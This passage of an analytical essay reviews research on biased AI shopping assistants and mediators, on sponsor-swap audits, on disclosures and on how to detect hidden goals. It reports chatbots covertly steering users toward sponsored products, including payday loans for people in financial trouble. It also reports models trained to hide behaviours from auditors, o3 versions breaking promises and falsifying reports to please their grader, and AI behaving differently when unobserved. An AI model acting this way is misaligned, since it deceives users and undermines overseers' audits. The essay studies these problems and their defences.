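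Salvi and colleagues also looked at how the chatbots steered users. Under open persuasion, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of other books. Caveats and warnings were 55 points more common for the unsponsored books, and perfunctory descriptions were 42 points more common. Outright falsehoods were rare. The caveats and perfunctory descriptions were the tactics most closely associated with users choosing a sponsored book, although this is a correlation, since the models chose their own tactics. A user who checked every statement about the sponsored book would have missed much of the steering, because it was in the descriptions of the other books.

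### Did the steering hurt anyone?

After choosing, participants could swap their book for \$1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between conditions. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions, by 3.2 points under chat placement and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points under search placement. Under open persuasion, 26 people, about a sixth of those who had kept their book, now gave it up, and five switched the other way.

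Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots created genuine conviction. It may also be a sign that participants didn't care much, since about two thirds of them preferred \$1 to a book with an average price of \$7.40. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the others, and someone steered from one decent novel to another lost little and had little to notice.

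The low detection rates therefore apply most directly to choices between similar products. A flight that costs twice as much as another should be easier to notice, at least if the assistant shows both prices. But real sponsors don't pay at random. A company with an inferior product may have the most to gain from paying, and a buyer who sees only the assistant's description may not learn that the product is inferior until much later, if ever.

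### Comparing answers

A group of users can find out more than any one member, particularly if they compare what they chose instead of how they felt. At the rates in the table, the group would need about 180 people in each condition to distinguish concealed persuasion from chat placement by counting sponsored choices, and about 1,100 by counting people who noticed bias. (Both figures are for an 80% chance of success and a 5% risk of a false alarm.) But the group would need to know which products are sponsored, and it would need to compare its results with those from an assistant that doesn't steer users.

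A difference between two users' answers proves very little by itself, because a system can answer the same question differently each time. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews 117 real shopping questions three times each, using fresh, logged-out sessions for the two chatbots. For 27% to 40% of the questions, depending on the system, an answer called some product "the best" in only one or two of the three attempts.

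ChatGPT and Gemini also drew on different sources, with an average overlap of only 5.4% in the websites they displayed for the same question. ChatGPT expressed a personal preference in 79% of the answers that named a product, compared with 7% for Gemini. If two friends ask about phones and get different recommendations, the reason could easily be chance or a difference in sources. Pupils can detect bias more easily by comparing school placements under a fixed rule, because the rule determines exactly which placement each of them should have got.

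### Changing only who pays

Researchers who study discrimination have long dealt with a similar problem by sending employers matching résumés under different names. Such tests have revealed racial and ethnic disparities, according to *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), a study of brand bias in AI search. The method also works on software. For *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), researchers set up pairs of automated TikTok accounts, one posing as a 16- or 17-year-old and the other as a 20- or 21-year-old, to see how age affected the advertisements they received.

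To test a mediator for commercial bias, an auditor keeps the question, the products and the prices the same and changes only the sponsor. For two hotels, A and B, the effect of payment is

$$P(\text{recommends A}\mid\text{A pays})-P(\text{recommends A}\mid\text{B pays}).$$

If an assistant recommends hotel A 70% of the time when A pays and 50% when hotel B does, payment accounts for the 20-point difference. If the rate stayed at 70% whoever paid, A might simply be the better hotel. Nobody has to measure the hotels' quality for this comparison, because it is the same whoever pays. But in studies of Amazon's rankings, researchers could never be sure that they had adjusted for everything shoppers care about.

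The auditor has to repeat each version because answers vary even when nothing changes. Detecting the 20-point effect reliably takes about 90 answers per version, and detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 390. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026), which changed only the description of the shopper, measured this variation first. When the researchers reran the same request, the overlap between the recommended brands was only 0.50 to 0.61, where 1 means no change. A shift counts as an effect of the shopper's description only if it exceeds this variation.

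### A trial audit of travel agents

Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, built a test of this general type for online travel agencies, which earn different commissions from different hotels and airlines. It has four steps:

1. A language model with instructions to maximise commission writes a message recommending a trip to a simulated traveller.
2. The auditor writes a second message about the same trip that gives only facts such as the price and the commission rate.
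3. Another language model reads each message as the traveller and scores how well the trip seems to fit, how trustworthy the message seems, how risky the purchase seems and how urgent it feels.
4. A fixed formula turns the scores into a decision to accept or refuse.

If the trip is worth $u$ to the traveller, costs $p$, and the traveller's budget is $b$, the traveller accepts when

$$u-p+b\,(0.03\,\text{fit}+0.015\,\text{trust}-0.025\,\text{risk}+0.01\,\text{urgency})\ \ge\ \tau b,$$

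where $\tau$ sets how good a deal the traveller demands. (The formula also limits a message's effect to 5% of the budget, but no message reached the limit.) Suppose the budget is \$1,000, the trip is worth \$80 more than it costs, and the traveller demands a gain of \$100. A sales message with scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4 adds \$32, so the traveller accepts. A factual message with scores of 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0 adds only \$10, so the traveller refuses. The auditor counts this pair as a case of steering.

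Liu ran 143 such pairs. With one model as the reader, 12 travellers accepted only after the sales message and one accepted only after the factual message, a net effect of 7.7 percentage points. With a second model the effect was 3.5 points, which could have been chance, but a larger run of 270 pairs showed a statistically significant effect of 3.0 points. The effect was largest when the agency's model had good information about what each traveller wanted.

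Liu suggests that a company could report "7.7 extra commission-steered recommendations" per 100 sessions, but this figure is easy to misread because the test included only travellers who were close to accepting. Most real customers would be further from accepting. The travellers are also simulated, and the test measures only the effect of the message, so it would miss an agent that steered by choosing which trip to recommend.

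Another problem is that one message is a sales pitch and the other a bare list of facts, so they differ in more than commission. An honest but enthusiastic recommendation might also win more acceptances than a list. A cleaner comparison would have the same model write both messages, with a different hotel paying the higher commission each time.

### Who can run the test, and what can go wrong

The operator can run this test easily because it controls who counts as a sponsor. Outsiders usually can't change that on a live assistant, so they have to rely on weaker comparisons, such as comparing its answers before and after a company starts to advertise.

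They also need to test the product that consumers use. Companies sell programmers direct access to their models, which is easier to test on a large scale. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to both versions almost simultaneously, and found that the sources the two versions displayed overlapped by only 12.0% on average for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. Finding no bias in the programmers' version is therefore weak evidence that the advice consumers get is unbiased.

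European law may give outsiders better access. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which subjects it to independent audits and requires it to give researchers access to data. To detect commercial bias, an auditor would benefit most from permission to rerun real questions with the advertisers swapped. An operator could still treat an auditor's accounts differently if it recognised them, so the auditor should also compare the results with a sample of ordinary users' conversations.

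Even with good access, an audit can fail through small technical errors. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight-booking tests of Wu and colleagues on twelve models in *Just Ask for a Table*. Their first attempt put the rate of sponsored recommendations at 4.7%, when the original results suggested about 65%. The language model classifying the answers had run out of space before giving a verdict, and their software had recorded each such case as unclear.

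After they fixed this, the rate still depended on the classifier. For the same 1,000 answers, it was 47% with GPT-4o as the classifier and 71% with the smaller GPT-4o mini. An operator that could choose the classifier could make its assistant look much better without changing the assistant. An auditor should publish the answers as well as the rate, as Maier and colleagues did.

### A sentence that protects the user

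Users who can't detect steering may still be able to prevent it. In the flight test, Maier and colleagues added one of four short requests to the customer's message. They tried this on ten openly available models and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

| What the customer adds | Sponsored flight, ten open models | Sponsored flight, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
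| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The customer's request for a table, which was no more than thirty tokens (roughly, short words) long, reduced sponsored recommendations to zero. An instruction from the operator telling GPT-4o to serve only the customer was less effective, reducing them from 45% to 26%.

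The title overstates the table's effect, though. The successful request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and the sponsored flight was never the cheapest. The same rule without a table worked nearly as well. A customer who cares about comfort or reliability can't state such a simple rule, and a table alone may help less, since the assistant still chooses what to put in it. The test gave the model both flights, but a real assistant might never retrieve the cheaper one, and its table would then look complete when it wasn't.

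The main exception is harmful products. In the test with payday lenders as sponsors, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a lender to a customer in financial trouble in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues didn't try their requests in this test, but they argue that neither comparison shopping nor better-informed users would solve the problem, because a person in financial trouble is unlikely to shop around. A comparison of payday lenders would also leave out the most important option, not borrowing from any of them. This is a reason to make the models themselves refuse such promotions.

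### Why labels do so little

In the book experiment, the warning and the labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, but this could have been chance, since the data are consistent with anything from a drop of 15 points to a rise of 4. The labels helped people notice the bias, but 60% of those who got both the warning and the labels still said they had noticed none. Pouryousef and colleagues likewise cite earlier research in which users often failed to recognise advertisements in chatbot answers despite a disclosure.

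The tactics described above suggest why. A shopper who sees the label can discount the praise for the sponsored book. But the chatbot has also undersold the other books, and nothing on the screen shows her which of them deserved more praise, so she may reasonably stay with the one book it described in detail.

Disclosure can also change how the adviser behaves. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of the coins in a jar with advice from others who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high, and those who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who didn't. The people they advised discounted the advice somewhat, but not enough. If disclosure leads an adviser to add another \$4, for example, and the listener to subtract another \$2, the listener ends up \$2 further from the truth.

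Cain and his colleagues suggested that advisers may feel freer to exaggerate once they have given a warning, and may also exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount their advice. But the language models in the book experiment used almost the same tactics with labels as without, although they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. An operator who found that labels reduced sales could still produce much the same effect as exaggeration by writing a more aggressive instruction.

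### Disclosing the instructions

More specific disclosures have worked better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without any disclosure, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label stating that the content was AI-generated. The label is close to what the EU's AI Act has required of chatbots since August 2026, but nearly everyone in the experiment already knew they were talking to an AI.

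A third group saw the same label and a quotation from the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. Some of the remaining effect may have been justified, since the chatbot was told to use facts and evidence.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, went further by disclosing manipulation during the conversation. A chatbot advised 488 people while pursuing a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money toward risky decisions. For about half of them, the screen flagged each manipulative reply and offered an explanation of the tactic and the hidden motive. The beliefs of people who saw flags moved 78% less toward the chatbot's aim than the beliefs of those who didn't.

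However, the flags came from the plan that the chatbot had to state before each reply. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and a language model hardly agreed with either. An independent browser tool would have only the text, so it couldn't yet provide such flags reliably. Both successful disclosures depended on knowing the chatbot's instructions or plans, which a dishonest operator could misreport. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

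Knowing about a bias doesn't always help people correct for it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a chatbot that took the user's side in real personal conflicts. Some of the 2,610 participants saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot less than participants who saw no warning, but they were about as convinced that they were in the right and no more willing to make amends. In the models of commissions, wary customers work out how far to discount the advice, but the participants who saw the warning don't seem to have discounted it, even though they were somewhat wary.

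The book and flight experiments concerned purchases, while these three concerned beliefs and personal conduct, so it is uncertain how much a shopper would gain from reading an assistant's instructions. Researchers could easily test this by repeating the book experiment and showing participants the assistant's actual instructions to promote certain books and play down the rest.

### The cost of seeing each kind of bias

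The evidence so far suggests that detection costs very different amounts for different kinds of bias.

| Kind of bias | Who can detect it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| A dearer sponsored product, with the alternatives in view | One user | A request to compare prices |
| Slanted descriptions of similar products | A large group, or an auditor | Roughly 100 to 400 answers per version, with the sponsor swapped |
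| Missing products or selective questions | An auditor | The full list of products and the records of many conversations |
| A secret instruction to favour a sponsor | Someone with access to the instructions | A legal duty to disclose them, and checks that they are the real ones |
| A slant from training that is the same whoever pays | Nobody, by swapping sponsors | Other methods, since no payment changes the answer |

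The operator can detect the first four kinds most cheaply, but it has the least reason to publish what it finds. Users have the strongest interest in the results but can't afford to produce them. The same mismatch arose in Gujarat, where the people who breathed the polluted air didn't choose the auditors. A similar remedy might work here. Regulators could require operators to run sponsor-swapping tests and publish the answers, while an independent body with its own funding repeated a random sample of the tests without warning. A few hundred answers per test would cost very little compared with advertising revenue. It would be harder to ensure that the auditor tests the same assistant, with the same instructions, that the public uses.

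## AI mediators whose goals were learned, not chosen

Swapping sponsors can reveal that a mediator favours whoever pays, but not that an AI mediator acquired a bias in training. Developers train a language model by scoring its answers and adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Nobody writes down the resulting goals or can yet reliably infer them from the weights.

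In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving an opinion on a contested subject. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, so it looked for its company's instead. If Grok had mediated a dispute about such a subject, it would have leaned toward its owner's views, although apparently nobody had told it to.

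### A rule that is fixed but hard to read

In Kydd's model, a party believes a mediator because it knows which side the mediator favours, so his argument fails when nobody knows. A fixed rule seems a more promising basis for trust, and an AI mediator may stick to one better than a person would. Once a developer stops training a model, its weights determine how likely it is to give each answer to each question. But the parties can learn the rule only by testing the model, and tests can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model favours one side in one conversation out of 1,000, a test of 1,000 random conversations has a 37% chance of missing the bias.

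Sometimes the other side needs to know the rule too. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes games in which a well-informed AI whose only goal is to help a player leaves that player worse off than having no AI. To illustrate, suppose a used car is equally likely to be good or bad, and neither the seller nor the buyer can tell which. A good car is worth \$80 to the seller and \$100 to the buyer, and a bad one is worth \$0 and \$20. At a price of \$50, each gains \$10 on average.

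Now suppose the buyer has an AI adviser that can tell good cars from bad ones. She would buy only a good car, so the seller would lose \$30 on every sale and would withdraw the offer. The buyer would do better if her adviser could promise to stay silent, but once it sees a bad car it has good reason to warn her. Freezing the adviser's weights could make the promise binding, though the seller would still have to check that those weights make it stay silent.

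A user who doesn't know the assistant's goal also risks losses. In the model of Yachbes and Tardos, the user knows the assistant's goal and its rule, so she can discount its answers correctly and never does worse than she would by guessing alone. A user who doesn't know the goal can't discount the answers correctly, and may be better off telling the assistant less.

### How much to tell an AI that may be hostile

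In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study how much information to give an AI that is either a perfect ally or a perfect enemy. In their medical example, a hospital gains 1 by giving a risky treatment to a patient who needs it, loses 1 by giving it to one who doesn't, and gets 0 for each patient it doesn't treat. Past records show what share of patients need the treatment, but not which ones.

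1. The hospital chooses an extra attribute, such as a pattern in patients' heartbeats, and lets the AI see who has it. The hospital knows how common the attribute is, but not how it relates to the need for treatment.
2. The AI, which does know, reports how likely patients with and without the attribute are to need treatment.
3. The hospital treats each group whose reported chance is at least one half.

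An aligned AI tells the truth, while a misaligned one can lie only in ways that fit the hospital's records, because the hospital would catch any other lie. Lin and Liu's information designer faced the same kind of limit when only the totals were public.

Suppose 40% of patients need treatment and 40% have the attribute. In both the best and worst cases, these are the same people. In the best case, the AI reports this and the hospital gains 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the AI reports that none of them needs treatment and that two thirds of the others do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report fits the records. The hospital then treats the 60% who don't need treatment and loses 0.6 per patient.

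In general, let $U(P,P^*)$ be the hospital's payoff when the AI reports $P$ and the truth is $P^*$. For a given attribute, the worst-case value $\underline v$ is the lowest payoff over all reports and truths that fit the records, and the best-case value $\overline v$ is the highest. If the hospital puts a probability $\alpha$ on the AI being misaligned, it can choose the attribute that maximises

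$$\alpha\,\underline v+(1-\alpha)\,\overline v.$$

A rarer attribute limits the damage. If only 10% of patients have it, the AI can't persuade the hospital to treat the other 90%. At least half of them, or 45% of all patients, would have to need treatment, and the records show that only 40% of all patients do. The AI can therefore help or harm only the 10%. The same is true whenever fewer than 20% of patients have the attribute.

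| Share of patients with the attribute | Best case | Worst case | Best choice if the chance of a misaligned AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |
| Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| No attribute given | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the compromise in the middle row loses its advantage. The hospital should then use the most informative attribute if the AI is more likely to be aligned than not, and otherwise tell it nothing.

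The same reasoning applies to deciding what to tell a mediator. Suppose a company uses an AI mediator to settle customers' complaints, and knows from experience that most complaints don't justify a refund. It could tell the mediator which customers own a product from a small faulty batch, but withhold everyone's full purchase history. A hostile mediator could then cause wrong refunds only within that small group. The company should judge information by how many decisions it could change. It must also keep its own records of how often refunds are justified, because those records prevent larger lies.

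The hospital can use an AI that it trusts even less if it can limit how strongly an attribute could indicate whether a patient needs treatment. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and the AI is as likely to be hostile as helpful. Without such a limit, the hospital gains nothing on average from consulting it. But if the hospital can find an attribute that 16% of patients have, and is sure that the chance of needing treatment is at least 16% both for patients who have it and for those who don't, the best case is a gain of 0.16 and the worst is a loss of 0.11. Consulting the AI is then slightly worthwhile. With a well-chosen limit, the hospital can benefit from some use of the AI until the chance that it is hostile reaches 71%.

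Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment to future work, though it is probably the most common case. A goal that emerges by accident in training is more likely to be odd than hostile. For instance, a mediator might favour whichever party writes more confidently. The worst case overstates the harm such a mediator would do, but it is a sensible bound for someone who can't describe the mediator's goal. Their model also covers only bad advice. A real mediator might pass one party's secrets to the other, which is another reason to tell it less.

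### Searching for a hidden goal

The parties could also try to find out what goals the mediator has learned. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. Some models subtly promoted themselves, and others leaned toward Russia's interests when discussing policy. An AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour.

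When the investigator could only hold ordinary conversations, it made at least one correct guess in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which made the model continue many pieces of plain text, raised this to 58.0%. The hardest models to investigate had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then had the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. The investigator succeeded with them 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool helped much. Tools for examining a model's internals did worse overall than the best tools that only feed it text.

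One hidden behaviour closely resembles a mediator's favouritism. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary questioning rarely revealed this, because an investigator would have to think of posing as an Anthropic researcher. A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation worked much better, because the invented users often said they worked at Anthropic. Using this tool, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another. A party that tests a mediator without posing as anyone else would miss this kind of favouritism.

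A clean audit should therefore reassure the parties only somewhat. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 40% chance that its AI is hostile, and an audit finds nothing. If such audits detect 58% of hostile models and never flag one that isn't hostile, the chance falls to 22%, low enough in the table above to give the AI the more informative attribute. If they detect only 22% of hostile models, the chance falls to 34%, which is slightly too high to do so. Even these detection rates are generous, because Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the answer and could pick out the one correct guess among ten.

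Real hidden goals could be easier or harder to find than these. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that goals implanted by narrow training may leave clearer traces than goals that emerge gradually. But a stronger investigator might do better than Haiku. In an earlier exercise they cite, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective.

### A mediator that wants a good score

Tirole proposed paying a supervisor for honest reports, which works if the supervisor wants money. An AI mediator has no bank account, and the models in the flight-booking tests hardly responded to the size of the operator's commission. A model's closest equivalent to pay is the score it received in training, and some models do seem to pursue high scores.

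*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examines versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of training, before any safety training. It tests whether the model aimed to satisfy its users and developers or its grader, the automated process that scores its work. Both goals lead to the same behavior when the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers changed the model's beliefs about what each favored. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and another copy on documents saying the reverse.

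Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its work. Copies from a late stage of training broke the promise 87% of the time if they believed the grader wanted the task done, and 9% if they believed it wanted honesty. For copies from an early stage, the figures were 40% and 24%. The pattern was similar in a test that tempted the model to falsify a report. In tests of coding style, the model also sided with the grader more as training went on, while its choices between users, leaders and the law changed comparatively little.

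These were coding agents, and OpenAI never released these versions, but the result suggests how a mediator could learn the wrong goal. Suppose a developer scores a mediator by how often the parties reach agreement. A mediator that learned to pursue this score would resemble Kydd's mediator who cares only about peace, and would tell each side that the other was ready to fight. Kydd's listener ignores such warnings because it knows the mediator's motive. Parties who took the AI for a neutral expert might believe the warnings and make needless concessions.

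The 9% figure is more encouraging, because the late version mostly kept its promise when it expected honesty to be rewarded. Whoever controls the scoring may therefore be able to make such a mediator honest, at least where the grader can recognise a lie. But the mediator may behave differently when it expects no grading, in which case good conduct during an audit is weak evidence of good conduct in private. Capture would also take a new form, because a party could gain more by influencing how the developer scores the mediator than by paying its operator.

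### Rivals that make the same mistakes

Several misaligned assistants might together serve a user, but only if their biases point in different directions. Nobody has directly measured whether learned goals differ in this way, though many studies have measured whether models from different companies make the same mistakes.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.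 A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

The evidence from forecasting is more striking but harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of this correlation would arise without any shared flaw, since two perfect forecasters would give the same probabilities and miss by the same amount when an unlikely outcome occurred. The difference between models and people still suggests that asking three models adds much less information than asking three people.

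Choosing models from different families helps only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the answer is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity and found an average correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. By the formula, this difference would reduce shared mistakes from 9.8% to 8.2% if error rates were 20%. The actual reduction was only to 8.9%, and another way of reading the models showed no reduction. Halving both error rates would cut shared mistakes to 4.2%, even at the higher correlation. The accuracy of a second AI chosen to check a mediator therefore matters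 more than which company made it.

All these studies measure factual errors, and two models can share mistakes without sharing goals. But similar data and training methods could plausibly produce both shared mistakes and shared goals. For example, if every developer rewards answers that users like, every assistant may learn to flatter. The market-alignment theorem gives no guarantee against a bias that all the assistants share, however many there are.

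The evidence is more encouraging for users who can check an argument. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that each of 130 graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models tested. In a set of open-ended mathematics problems, 5.2% were solved by none of the 17 models tested. In the study of Colombian law, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Voting loses these correct answers when a mistaken majority outvotes the model that is right. In the courtroom example, by contrast, one lawyer with good evidence is enough. If models are often right about different things, rivalry could still work where the dissenting model can show proof that the user is able to judge. It would help much less where the user has only the models' opinions.

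### Experiments with AI mediators

Several recent experiments put a mediator among AI agents and found that it helped. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language models played games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Without help, all the recent models defected. Mediation and binding contracts were the most effective of the four remedies compared.

The mediator in *CoopEval* is more powerful than one that only recommends moves, because players can delegate their move to it. It is also more transparent, because its whole plan is public in advance. Suppose two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A mediator can announce that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player if only that player delegates. Delegating is at least as good as any other move, whatever the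 other player does.

A biased mediator could also keep both players delegating. Suppose it announces that when both delegate, it will toss a coin, and on heads it will make column cooperate while row defects. Row now gets 2.5 on average. Column gets 1, the same as if both defected, so it has no reason to leave. The total is 3.5 instead of 4. An experimenter who measured only total payoffs or delegation rates might call this mediator a success, although row gets all of the benefit.

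*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 invented scenarios, such as two governments deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. The models failed to choose the action that was best for everyone 39% of the time. They chose that action 77% of the time in scenarios built like the game Chicken, but only 47% of the time in those built like the prisoner's dilemma. Mediation improved choices more than the other remedies tested. This shows that mediation can help, but not how much of the benefit would remain if the mediator favoured one side.

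In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated a market in which 18 AI agents bartered three goods and could cheat by taking a partner's goods without delivering their own. Agents proposed and voted on rules for a mediator, which then carried out any trade that both sides entrusted to it. Over 200 rounds, as the researchers added more cheats, honest agents earned 29% more with the mediator than with communication alone. The most effective attack by AI-driven cheats cut these earnings by 13.3%.

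Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so chance could explain much of what they found. One clumsy attack raised honest agents' earnings by 14%, more than the best attack lowered them. Ng and Shen also describe the mediator as neutral, and the simulation software controls it, so no attacker could bribe it or change its goal. Agents sent 57.8% of their trades through the mediator, so an attacker who captured it could have influenced more than half of the market.

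Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested an AI mediator with pairs of people negotiating the sale of a web domain. After some pairs had agreed on a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both sides accepted. Both accepted 87% of the time, and the mediated pairs were more satisfied with the outcome than pairs without a mediator. The revisions rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms.

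Here too the mediator had instructions to serve both sides, and there was no biased version to compare it with. The design would limit what a biased mediator could do, because each person already had a signed deal to fall back on. Someone who understood the new terms would never accept a worse deal, although the mediator could give most of the extra gains to its favourite. A biased mediator could also exploit terms that one side didn't understand, and the high acceptance rate gives some reason to worry that people would not read them closely.

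The nearest evidence about AI mediators with private information and bad goals comes from AI players in a hidden-role game. *Even More Deception* (2026) studies a game in which one player, the Seer, can check other players' secret roles. Giving the Seer a selfish or malevolent goal had particularly strong effects, because other players rely on what it tells them. A benevolent Seer claimed its role or reported a check in 53% of its statements, a malevolent one in 45% and a selfish one in 37%. A hostile mediator might likewise seem almost as forthcoming as a helpful one. But the Seer competes in the game and the researchers gave it its goal, so it is only a rough guide to how a mediator with a goal nobody chose would behave.
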